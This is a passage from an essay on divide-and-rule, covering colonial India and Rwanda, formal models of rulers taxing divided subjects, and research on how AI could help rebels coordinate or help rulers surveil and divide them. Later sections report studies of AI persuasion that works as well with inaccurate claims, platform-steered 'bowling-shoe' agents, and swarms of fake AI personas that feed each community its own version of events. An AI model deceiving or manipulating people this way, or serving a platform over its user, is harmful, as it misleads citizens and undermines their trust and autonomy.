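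Muslims in Bengal and the Punjab had lost council seats so that Muslims elsewhere could have extra ones. This mattered little while the councils could only debate, but reforms in 1919 gave elected provincial ministers control over schools and local government, with jobs and grants to hand out. Bengali Muslims so now had good reason to want 53 percent of the seats instead of 40. In 1923 the Bengal Congress leader C. R. Das promised Muslims a majority of the province's government posts, but the national party rejected his agreement.

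The joint campaign also collapsed. Gandhi suspended mass civil disobedience in 1922 after a crowd killed a group of policemen, and in 1924 Turkey itself abolished the caliphate. Riots between Hindus and Muslims became more frequent. In 1928 an all-party committee led by Motilal Nehru of Congress proposed abolishing separate electorates. Muhammad Ali Jinnah, who had helped negotiate the Lucknow Pact, asked in return for a third of the seats in the central legislature for Muslims, but was refused.

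The pact also had a commitment problem. In 1916 Congress needed the League's help to get concessions from the British, who could enforce any settlement they wrote into law. But if the British left, a Hindu majority could change the rules. Muslims therefore found the pact's promises harder to believe with each step towards self-government, even as those promises became more important to them.

### Identity cards in Rwanda

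When Belgium took Rwanda from Germany in 1916, a Tutsi king ruled a population of mostly Hutu farmers and a minority of Tutsi, many of whom kept cattle. The two groups spoke the same language and lived on the same hills. The line between them already mattered, because King Rwabugiri's chiefs had imposed a hated form of unpaid labour on Hutu farmers in the late nineteenth century. But a Hutu family that acquired cattle and powerful friends could sometimes become Tutsi over time.

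In Rwanda before 1926, a hill could have several chiefs, with separate authority over farmland, pasture and soldiers, and the land chief was often a Hutu. A farmer mistreated by one chief could turn to another for protection. From 1926 the Belgians merged these posts and gave almost all the merged posts to Tutsi. By 1959 Tutsi held 43 of the 45 chiefdoms and 549 of the 559 sub-chiefdoms. The chiefs collected taxes and forced labour for the Belgians, so Hutu farmers now experienced colonial rule mainly through Tutsi chiefs. The best government school also took mostly Tutsi pupils.

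In the early 1930s the Belgians in Rwanda registered the population and issued identity cards that gave each person's group, which children took from their fathers. A Hutu with an education and some money could no longer hope to become Tutsi, so his best chance of a better post was to improve the position of all Hutu. The policy therefore gave the Hutu majority both a grievance and leaders. In 1957 a group of these leaders published a manifesto against the Tutsi monopoly of office. They wanted to keep the group labels on the cards because otherwise nobody could measure the discrimination.

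The Belgians had reasons for this policy other than preventing a joint revolt. They believed the Tutsi were a superior race of natural rulers, and governing through existing chiefs was cheap. Their conduct in the late 1950s looks more like divide and rule. Tutsi leaders had begun to demand early independence, and when Hutu rose against the Tutsi chiefs in 1959, Belgian officials backed the Hutu and gave them many of the chiefs' posts.

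Rwanda kept the cards after independence in 1962. During the genocide of 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Militias at roadblocks used the cards to pick out travellers to kill. In hill communities where people had grown up together, the killers seldom needed the cards because they already knew who was Tutsi.

### What the British intended

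Indian nationalists, and many historians since, have argued that the British divided Hindus and Muslims deliberately. Risley's notes are their best evidence, but ministers' private letters also support the argument. In 1862 Charles Wood, the secretary of state for India, advised the viceroy to keep playing one part of the population off against another. In 1887 a later secretary of state, Viscount Cross, told another viceroy that religious division was greatly to Britain's advantage. Both men were writing to colleagues, so they had little reason to pretend. Still, they could have welcomed the division without having caused it.

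The records of how Muslims got separate electorates suggest opportunism instead. In August 1906 Mohsin-ul-Mulk, the secretary of a Muslim college at Aligarh, asked its British principal to help arrange a meeting with the viceroy, Lord Minto. That October, 35 Muslim notables asked Minto for separate representation, and he expressed sympathy. An official wrote to Lady Minto that this had kept 62 million people from joining the "seditious opposition". But in 1908 John Morley, the secretary of state in London, proposed joint electoral colleges, and he gave way only after the Muslim League protested. Minto and Morley seem unlikely to have been following a settled plan. The Muslim leader Mohamed Ali told the British "We divide and you rule" at a conference in London in 1930.

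Other scholars, such as the anthropologist Bernard Cohn, put more weight on the unintended effects of classification. The census reports, gazetteers and caste association petitions they rely on show officials struggling to fit people into categories, and Indians learning to use those categories to make claims on the government. An official who only wanted orderly statistics could have hardened a boundary between groups as much as one who wanted to prevent a revolt.

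These explanations fit different policies. The case for a deliberate plan is strongest for the partition of Bengal, though the province really was too large. The separate electorates look more like an offer Minto was glad to accept, and the early censuses seem to have had consequences nobody foresaw. But Risley took part in both the classifying and the dividing, having ranked the castes of India only three years before he wrote about splitting up Bengal.

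None of these documents can show how Hindus and Muslims would have got on without the British. The historian Christopher Bayly has shown that religious riots took place in India before British rule. In a draft paper, *Precolonial Ethnic Violence* (2018), Verghese and Foa listed all the conflicts between Hindu and Muslim states from 1000 to 1850. They found that places with more of these conflicts tended to have more riots in recent times, and that the relationship begins with conflicts from around 1700, before the British ruled most of the country. A war between a Hindu king and a Muslim one isn't a fight between neighbours, and many armies included both faiths, but the result makes it harder to believe that the British created the division from nothing.

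### Jaipur and Ajmer

Princes governed part of India under British supervision, so their territories can also be compared with those the British ruled directly. Ajay Verghese, in *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Violence in India* (2016), combined five case studies with statistics on 589 districts. Two of his cases, Jaipur and Ajmer, are neighbours in the north with the same language and a similar mix of religions and castes. A prince ruled Jaipur, and the British ruled Ajmer directly. When Hindu activists destroyed the mosque at Ayodhya in 1992, there were riots in Jaipur but not in Ajmer. In 2008, during a regional conflict over job quotas for lower castes, there were riots in Ajmer but not in Jaipur.

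Verghese finds more religious violence in India's former princely states, and more caste and tribal violence in its former British provinces. He attributes this to differences between princely and British policies towards ethnic groups. *Conquest and Conflict*, which covers 589 districts, finds that the Maoist insurgency was stronger between 1980 and 2011 where British influence had been greater. Its explanations include unequal landholding and upper-caste dominance of local administration.

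The provinces under direct British rule had fewer religious riots than the princely states, which counts against direct rule as the main cause of Hindu–Muslim violence. But the princely states were only partly separate from British India. People in Jaipur read newspapers from Delhi and heard about the separate electorates, and the partition of 1947 affected them too. The comparison can show what direct rule did to a district, but it can't remove the effects of British policy on the whole country. In the Berkley Center's *British Rule and Hindu-Muslim Riots in India*, Verghese himself writes that the separate electorates undoubtedly promoted violence.

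### Censuses, seats and civil wars

Several studies have looked for such effects across many countries. In *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, Lieberman and Singh (2017) collected census questionnaires from around the world and found more ethnic conflict where governments had counted people by ethnic category. They checked the result by using other measures of ethnic groups, leaving out particular countries and regions, and allowing for missing questionnaires. These checks can't rule out that governments are more likely to count groups that are already rivals.

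*The colonial origins of ethnic warfare* (Lange, Jeong and Amasyali, 2021) compares the use of four colonial policies with the outbreak of 63 ethnic civil wars up to 2010 in 50 former British and French colonies that became independent after 1945. The policies were counting people by community, teaching in several local languages, governing through customary authorities, and giving some communities their own legislative seats or separate electorates.

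Special representation was the only policy associated with more wars. The odds of a war starting in a given year were 2.8 to 4.6 times higher with it, depending on which other factors the analysis included. If a country without it had a 1 percent chance of a war starting each year, a factor of 4 would raise this to just under 4 percent. The association was strongest just after independence, when the estimated factor was about 17, with a plausible range of 5 to 64. After thirty years it had fallen to about 4.

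Lange and colleagues found that census categories made no clear difference to civil war, which doesn't fit well with Lieberman and Singh's result. But the two studies cover different countries and define conflict differently, with Lange and colleagues counting only civil wars. Counting people by group may start quarrels over jobs and seats without leading to war.

In most of the calculations, colonies where customary courts heard more cases had fewer wars. Lange and colleagues note that the effect may depend on whether all communities get the same treatment. In what are now north-eastern India and northern Myanmar, the British let small peoples govern themselves while ruling their larger neighbours directly. After independence, governments tried to take this autonomy away, and these peoples fought back.

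The British gave some communities special representation in about half of these colonies, and the French in about a sixth. But the odds of war differed little overall between British and French colonies. A study that compares only the two empires can therefore miss the effects of particular policies. Lange and colleagues also say their results show correlation rather than cause. Minorities often ask for their own seats because they already fear the majority, as the men who visited Minto did, and the same fear could lead to war later.

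Groups without a share in government rebel more often, but governments may exclude them because they expect them to rebel. *Who Inherits the State?* (Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman, 2016) addresses this problem by comparing former French and British colonies. The French tended to govern from the coast and gave little power to the leaders of distant peoples, while the British more often left such leaders in place. A group's distance from the coast therefore affected its chance of a place in the first independent government differently in the two empires. Using only the differences in inclusion that arose this way, the study found that inclusion reduces conflict, and by more than earlier studies had suggested.

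This works only if the empires didn't affect later wars in some other way. But France kept intervening in its former colonies, which could have prevented civil wars. The result is still useful for judging colonial policy, because it suggests that both old hatreds and the distribution of offices at independence mattered.

### Do quarrels among subjects help the ruler?

In chapter 20 of *The Prince*, written in about 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli thought that keeping subjects divided helps a ruler only in peacetime. Florentines used to say that they had to use factions to hold the city of Pistoia. The Venetians kept the Guelf and Ghibelline parties alive in the cities they ruled, but never let their disputes lead to bloodshed. He reasoned that a divided city falls at once when an enemy arrives, because the weaker faction joins the enemy and the other can't hold out alone.

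His example was the battle of Agnadello in 1509, where a French army defeated the Venetians, who then lost most of their mainland cities within weeks. Divisions within the cities helped both sides. Many local nobles welcomed the invaders, but many townsmen and peasants stayed loyal to Venice, which retook Padua that July and had recovered most of its territory by 1517.

When Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 men, the Incas had just fought a civil war, and several of the peoples they had conquered joined the Spaniards. These peoples included the Cañari, many of whom the Incas had resettled far from their home in what is now Ecuador.

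The political scientist Brenton Kenkel has put Machiavelli's point into a formal model. An outsider attacks a society of several groups, and each group divides its effort between fighting him and preparing to take power if he loses. The more groups there are, the less likely each is to end up in power, and the less it gains by defeating the outsider. Suppose the outsider is as strong as the whole society would be if it put all its effort into defense. He has a 50 percent chance of winning against a united people. With simple assumptions about how effort turns into strength, his chance rises to about 71 percent against two groups and 82 percent against four.

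### Taxing people who fight each other

In *Social Conflict and the Predatory State*, Kenkel (2023) also asks how quarrels affect a ruler who faces no invader. In his main model, groups divide their labour between producing goods, resisting taxes and fighting each other over whatever the ruler leaves them. An appendix gives formulas for a simple case, in which each group's share of the remaining goods equals its share of the fighting. The results below assume that the whole population has one unit of labour and that a unit of labour produces one unit of goods.

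| Number of groups | Goods produced | Highest tax rate without resistance | Ruler's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 |

Two groups spend half their labour on fighting, and four groups spend three quarters of it. The ruler can charge a higher tax rate because his subjects have less left to protect by resisting, but there is so much less to tax that he ends up poorer. Taxing one of two identical groups more heavily doesn't help him either. That group works less and fights more, so it takes goods from the other group, which then also has less reason to work.

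The answer changes if the ruler lives on a mine that yields the same income however little his subjects work. Suppose the mine yields 1. A united people with nothing else to do puts all its labour into resistance, which in this example leaves the ruler with nothing. He keeps 0.50 if there are two groups and 0.75 if there are four, because they direct more of their effort against each other.

A ruler who draws income from both a mine and his people's production can do worst with an intermediate number of groups. If the mine yields half of what a united people could produce, his revenue is about 0.43 with two groups, 0.33 with three and 0.45 with ten. By this reasoning, Mobutu, who relied on copper and foreign aid, could profit from quarrels that would have hurt a government dependent on its peasants' harvests. British India depended heavily on the land tax, at least in the nineteenth century,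 so its officials had good reason to stop riots, even if some officials liked the distrust behind the violence.

### The case for dividing anyway

In Kenkel's model, resistance reduces the taxes a ruler collects but can't remove him from power. A real ruler might give up some revenue to stay in power. Suppose he could collect 0.50 a year from a united people, with a 10 percent chance each year that they overthrow him. He would last ten years on average and collect 5 in total. If dividing them into two groups reduced his revenue to 0.33 a year and the yearly risk to 4 percent, he would last 25 years on average and collect about 8.3. Division at that level of revenue increases his expected total as long as it brings the yearly risk below about 6.7 percent.

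According to a post on the blog Duck of Minerva about an early version of his paper, Kenkel called divide and conquer a "second best strategy", meaning that a ruler would prefer united subjects but should exploit any divisions he finds. A reader replied that uniting people makes sense only if the ruler can expect them to be loyal, because otherwise he is helping to organise a more dangerous revolt.

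De Luca, Sekeris and Vargas (2017), in *Beyond Divide and Rule*, go further and argue that a weak ruler may gain by letting groups fight a civil war. The fighting reduces production, as it does in Kenkel's model, but it lets the ruler put more of his resources into raising the tax rate. They find this more likely where natural resources are plentiful and unevenly divided among the groups, and report that data from many countries support the theory.

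A ruler can get most of the protection he wants, with little disruption, from subjects who distrust each other but keep working and don't fight. Hindus and Muslims who voted separately could still trade and farm together, and the Venetians tried to keep their factions hostile but peaceful. But a ruler may not be able to hold the hostility at that level, or to end it when his interests change.

After the Second World War the British wanted to leave behind a united India with a single army, and they hoped the country would be an ally. In 1946 three British ministers spent more than three months in India and proposed a loose federation. Congress and the Muslim League both accepted the plan at first but disagreed about what it meant, and the League withdrew in July. That August at least 4,000 people died in riots between Hindus and Muslims in Calcutta. A year later Britain divided both India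 and Bengal between two new states.

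## What AI gives people trying to act together

Negotiators could have used a chatbot to write a hundred drafts of the 1946 plan for a united India in an afternoon, and to survey Congress and the Muslim League on how each understood the wording. That might have exposed their disagreement sooner, but it wouldn't have made the League believe that a Hindu majority would keep its promises after the British left.

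People who want to act together have to find each other, understand each other's language, agree on terms, trust each other's promises, and act at about the same time. Most experiments with AI concern agreeing on terms. Researchers have proposed many uses of AI for the other four but tested few of them.

### Finding allies

In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the research institute Forethought describes six tools it thinks AI could soon make possible. One is "background networking", in which each person would have an AI helper that reads their posts, emails and chatbot conversations and builds a private profile of what they want. The helpers would search a shared registry and tell two people about each other only if they seemed a good match. Forethought thinks current systems could already run a small version.

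Such a helper might have suited Kuran's East Germans, who hid their opinions from one another. A registry could also keep every name hidden until enough people had joined, say 1,000 willing strikers in a town, so that nobody had to come forward while the list was short. But if 600 residents had signed, the police could open 400 fake accounts, and the registry would then give them the 600 residents' names.

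Forethought admits it doesn't know how to solve a related problem: if information about what people want is easy to get, a state can use it for surveillance, but if it is completely private, criminals can use that privacy to collude. It also warns that confidential tools could help a small group plot a coup.

Much depends on who runs the AI agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A platform can steer the agents it lends to serve the platform's interests. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that shoppers can't see how an agent was designed, whether it has a reason to favour sponsored products, or whether it will keep their information private.

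A dissident has the same problem with more at stake. A government with power over the company could make it report certain conversations, change the helper's answers, or switch the helper off on the morning of a march. A movement could instead run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, but it would need the equipment and skill, and the police could seize the computers.

### Translating between peoples

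Machine translation is already in everyday use. It works well for the most widely spoken languages and less well for languages with little written text to learn from, which often include those of small or remote peoples.

If the hill people and the coast people had no common language, their leaders would once have needed an interpreter, who could inform on both to the ruler. A phone can now translate for them. But if neither side can check the translation, whoever controls the software could turn a promise into an insult without having to forge a letter.

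The claim that better translation would lead to more joint revolts is still conjecture. Hutu and Tutsi were divided despite sharing a language, as were Hindu and Muslim Bengalis.

### Drafting terms both sides accept

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It uses large language models, the kind of AI system that chatbots run on. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

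1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner, or a few of the leading statements to choose from.
5. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

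Suppose a group of three coast people and two hill people is choosing between a statement that favours the coast, one that favours the hills and a compromise. If all three coast people like their own statement best and the compromise second, their statement beats each of the others by three votes to two. If just one of them prefers the compromise, the compromise beats each of the others by three to two. The method can therefore find a compromise here only if somebody on the larger side wants one.

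*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That is a modest lead, but the AI produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its share.

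The designer decides how the machine counts the predicted votes. Tessler and colleagues note that a different counting rule could amplify minority voices. A ruler who ran the mediator could also choose a rule that favoured one group, and the members would see only a reasonable-looking paragraph. Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus.

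People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study that asked 1,850 Germans about AI in public deliberation and found them less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it. But the study didn't test how they would react to anything an AI mediator had written.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The Habermas Machine's participants, by contrast, were not divided by war. The process combined language models with a method that ranks statements by how well they appeal to both sides. It produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 percent of the participants on each side supported. However, the participants already worked for peace, and without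 a comparison group it is hard to say how much the AI contributed.

Later experiments have tried AI in other roles. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot joined ten-minute discussions among four or five people and raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. The bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was AI. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people thought through an issue with an AI system before their group met. Their opinions shifted about as much as those in the comparison groups, so the AI doesn't seem to have steered them. The results suggest that it may have helped groups converge.

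AI doesn't reliably improve how groups see each other, though. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that the effect depended on the design of the conversation, especially which side the participant had to argue.

An AI mediator can read a million opinions, but people still have to write them and come back to read the replies. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on AI mediation and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people. These representatives would have to predict how the people they represent would respond to an argument. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a small test in which 20 people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Participants with and without job-hunting experience started 2.6 points apart on the study's scale and finished 0.6 apart. Simulations of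 the same people closed the gap by only about a third as much. On the paper's reasoning task, however, the simulated groups agreed more than the human groups had. A leader who relied on such simulations could therefore miss an alliance that followers would accept, or announce one that they would reject.

### Sending an agent to bargain

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the cost of finding partners and of negotiating and enforcing contracts shapes how people organise business. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could make much of this work very cheap. Agents can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because running them costs little. Agents for an emperor's 20 provinces could all sound each other out, pair by pair, in the same week.

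When messages are easy to produce, useful ones can also get lost. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of employers who receive so many AI-written job applications that they struggle to pick the right candidate. A provincial leader with thousands of offers of alliance might similarly overlook the only serious one. Their chapter makes an argument about markets and presents no new data. Unlike rebels, the buyers and sellers it discusses can usually go to court.

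*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of AI help with 243 people. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to each player, and players knew only their own values. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved about 54 percent of the greatest possible gain.

| Kind of help | How it worked | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points | Players who would choose it again |
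|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | AI suggested a move and the player decided | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | The player drafted a move and AI commented | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | AI moved without asking | +8.4 | 19% |

The abstract describes the delegate's gain as significant, but the gain is not significant after the paper's own correction for three comparisons. The advisor and coach were also at a disadvantage, because the AI used about ten of the 60 seconds players had for each proposal. Still, Zhu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the pattern. Players tended to change or ignore the AI's suggestions in favour of cautious, even swaps, and so missed some possible gains.

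A group that sends an AI delegate may also get worse terms. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), three players divided 12 points, and any two could make a deal that left out the third. Players saw each opponent labeled as human or AI, but all 2,234 participants were human. In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned about 18 percent less.

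Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind first offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. The "AIs" were included in the final deal in 83.5 percent of rounds and the "humans" in 88.2 percent, but most of the gap in points received came from the "AIs" getting smaller shares when they were included. Telling players that the AI was acting for a human made little difference. The players were Americans playing for small sums, and people may treat AI delegates differently as they get used to them.

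Agents also differ in skill. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let its models trade the belongings of 69 employees, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose results counted. In parallel markets, some employees had a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, but the result suggests that a poor province with a weaker model could lose repeatedly to a rich one without noticing.

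An agent may also be too agreeable. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. A ruler could cheaply buy off a headman who bargained through such an agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge agents by how well they serve the people they represent, rather than by how closely they imitate human bargaining.

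### Trusting the other side's promises

Forethought also proposes AI auditors. Two groups would agree on what to ask, and the auditor would read one group's confidential records, report the answers to both groups and delete its copy of the records. The coast people could prove that they had 5,000 rifles, or that they weren't negotiating with the palace, without showing the hill people the rest of their records.

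In the example of the hills and the coast, a 50% chance that the coast would seize the spoils raised the hill people's threshold to about 0.67. If better assurances cut that chance to 10%, joint victory would be worth 5.2 to them, and their threshold would fall to about 0.43.

Nobody has shown that an auditor could provide such assurances between rebels. It could report what the coast's leaders have and what they are planning now, but even sincere leaders might change their minds once they hold the treasury. Forethought also imagines AI arbitrators that could settle disputes and release money from escrow, where a third party keeps it until both sides have done what they promised. That could work for a shared war chest, but not for a capital city, because a third party can't hold one in escrow.

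The technology isn't ready either. According to Forethought, the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and current systems can't handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events. The two groups also have reason to mislead a mediator. The hill people may get a larger share of the spoils if they exaggerate their reluctance to fight. A ruler who gained control of the auditor could read in a day what the Stasi would have needed many informers to collect.

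### Choosing a prime minister on Discord

After their protests brought down the government in September 2025, young Nepalis had to agree on a leader within days. The movement had no party behind it, and nobody had clear authority to negotiate for it. Many protesters turned to Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers and among those the government had blocked.

Al Jazeera's *'More egalitarian'* describes hours of debate in which participants questioned protest leaders and tried to contact possible candidates. So many people wanted to join that organisers streamed the debate on YouTube, where about 6,000 more could watch. Sankaran's *Sushila Karki* (2025) reports that protest representatives held several polls during the week. Outlook India's *The New Faces of Power* (2025) lists five candidates, from whom participants chose Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice with a reputation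 for fighting corruption.

Discord users could only nominate Karki. BTI Project's *Nepal's Gen Z Uprising and the Fight to Rebuild a Broken Democracy* (2025) reports that the president appointed her on 12 September after consulting political leaders and civil society representatives. The army chief agreed, according to The Independent's *Country picks its new prime minister via Discord amid social media ban* (2025). The army had already been reluctant to act against the protests. BTI Project adds that Karki's lack of party ties made her acceptable to both the protesters and established politicians.

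As with a speech in a market square, thousands of people in the debate heard the same arguments and saw the same result, which the president and the army could also see. None of this required AI. Some participants may have used chatbots to write or translate messages, but it isn't known how many did or whether it affected the choice.

The process was also easy to infiltrate. Discord doesn't require proof of nationality, and one person can open several accounts, so foreigners, officials and supporters of the old government could have voted, some of them more than once. Nobody knows how many did. If 5,000 real voters split 2,700 to 2,300, just 401 fake accounts voting for the losing side would change the winner. Running 401 accounts that also argue convincingly for hours used to take a large staff, but language models could now do most of the work.

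The consultations in Nepal gave some protection against a rigged result, because the politicians and the army had their own sources of information about what the protesters wanted. The protesters could also have returned to the streets if the president had appointed someone they disliked.

### Moving at the same moment

Nepalis voted on Discord after their government had fallen, and people still planning a revolt have much more to fear. An AI mediator might draft a plan, with a date and a division of the spoils, that every hill and coast villager approves. But villagers give up nothing by approving a plan, so their approval doesn't show that they will revolt. If a people that revolts alone would lose 14, the hill people still won't revolt unless they think the chance of the coast joining them is at least 0.7.

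The coast's promise to join a revolt may not help the hills. Suppose that when the hills revolt alone, the ruler sends his tax collectors' guards there and the coast escapes a year's taxes, a gain of 1. The coast now wants the hills to revolt whether or not it means to join, so it will promise to join either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this weakness in 1990, and sending the promise faster or translating it better doesn't fix the problem. In practice promises can still help, as they sometimes did in Cason and Mui's experiments.

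Personal AI assistants could make it harder to create common knowledge. If a million people each hear from their own assistant that the town is ready, nobody can see what the others heard. A single public announcement would work better, if people believed it.

Fake supporters make public counts of support less convincing too. Suppose a general strike needs 10,000 people, and 12,000 have pledged online to join. If at most a tenth of the pledges are fake, at least 10,800 are real and the strike can go ahead. If as many as half could be fake, there may be only 6,000 strikers. As with informers, the ruler benefits from this doubt even if he hasn't created any fake accounts.

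A crowd in the street is still much harder to fake than online support. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to respond to easily produced AI content by charging for posts or checking that users are human. One existing system scans people's irises to establish that each is a different person, and its designers say it can protect privacy. But a movement can use it only if most of its members have already been scanned, and many would hesitate to give anyone a biometric record before a revolt.

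Perfect communication would leave other barriers to joint action in place. A striker who knows how many others will turn out can also see how little his own presence matters. The Hong Kong students who stayed home after learning that turnout would be high had accurate information. Two peoples who want the same valley would still want it even if translation let them understand each other's claims.

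The ruler can also still bribe one side. If the bribe is worth more to the coast people than freedom, as it can be in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an AI adviser loyal to them would tell them to accept it.

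## What AI gives the ruler

To keep rival groups apart with bribes, a ruler has to know who would take one and how little they would accept. Rulers used to learn this from informers and clerks, who were expensive, missed a great deal and sometimes lied. Software can now do much of this work. It can also write to millions of people in whatever voice the ruler chooses, and in time it may replace the soldiers and officials whose consent he needs.

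### Reading everything

Suppose 16 million people each write or say 5,000 words a day within reach of a phone, which makes 80 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the ruler would need about 670,000 people to read everything. At an assumed price of a dollar per million words, software could do it for $80,000 a day. The Stasi, in a country of about that size, had to rely on informers to tell it whom to watch.

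Software can also link records that no clerk would have time to compare. It can match a face in a crowd to an identity card, find the phones that were nearby, and check whether any of their owners recently paid a printer. A secret circle used to be safe if none of its members was an informer. If the police can listen through one phone in ten, a circle of 30 people who all bring their phones has about a 4 percent chance of meeting in private.

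Group members can leave their phones at home to avoid being monitored, but this makes it harder to organise. Monitoring by machine may also do less than informers did to turn friends against each other, because people who fear their phones can still trust friends and relatives when they talk in person without them.

### What facial recognition did in China

The best evidence that such monitoring reduces protest comes from facial recognition, an older technology. To study its use in China, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

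Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. Purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations for each one-standard-deviation increase in unrest. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when it was based only on differences in unrest attributable to the weather.

Comparing places with more and less facial recognition wouldn't show whether the purchases worked, because police bought it where they had already had trouble. The study therefore used the weather again. Weather that usually made unrest more likely had less effect where police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect by about a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought surveillance cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had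 bought.

The estimate of a one-quarter reduction is imprecise, and in two of the four calculations it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Police who bought the technology might also have become better at keeping protests out of the news, which would look the same in the data. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

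Other governments have since bought the same kind of technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import it from China after unrest at home. The quality of the buyers' institutions declined at the same time, but the imports may not have been the cause, since rulers who were already weakening the courts may have bought surveillance systems for the same reason. Neither study measured the effect of software that reads people's messages as well as recognising their faces.

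### Talking people out of an alliance

Once a ruler knows who is wavering, he can try to persuade them to stay home. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Most of the human persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them included four world champions.

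| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

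In another experiment, AI persuaded participants to donate more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline might not matter to a ruler who only needs people to stay home on the day of a strike. But the participants had volunteered for paid research, whereas someone who suspects the ruler of running a chatbot can close the conversation. The participants were also judging policies rather than deciding whether to trust an ally with their lives.

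An opposition could use the same systems, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small groups compete with richer ones. But even if both sides have equal access, the companies that build the systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for. A ruler who controls those companies could have their chatbots tell the hill people that the coastal people will betray them, and refuse to help anyone argue the opposite.

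### False neighbours

The FBI agents who sent forged letters to the Panthers and SDS couldn't easily keep up a friendship with the people they were deceiving. An AI persona can answer replies, remember what people have told it and stay in touch for months. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of such personas that pursue a common goal with little human supervision. The personas write in different styles and adapt to how people respond.

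Suppose 200 hill people each post once a day on a forum that coast people also read. A ruler adds 40 false hill people who each post five times a day, so half of the posts are his. If all the false posts say that the coast deserves to lose its harbour, a coast reader may conclude that about half of the hill people agree. With little extra effort, the ruler can also add false coast people to mislead hill readers. Schroeder and colleagues warn that such personas could give each community its own version of events, designed to keep groups apart.

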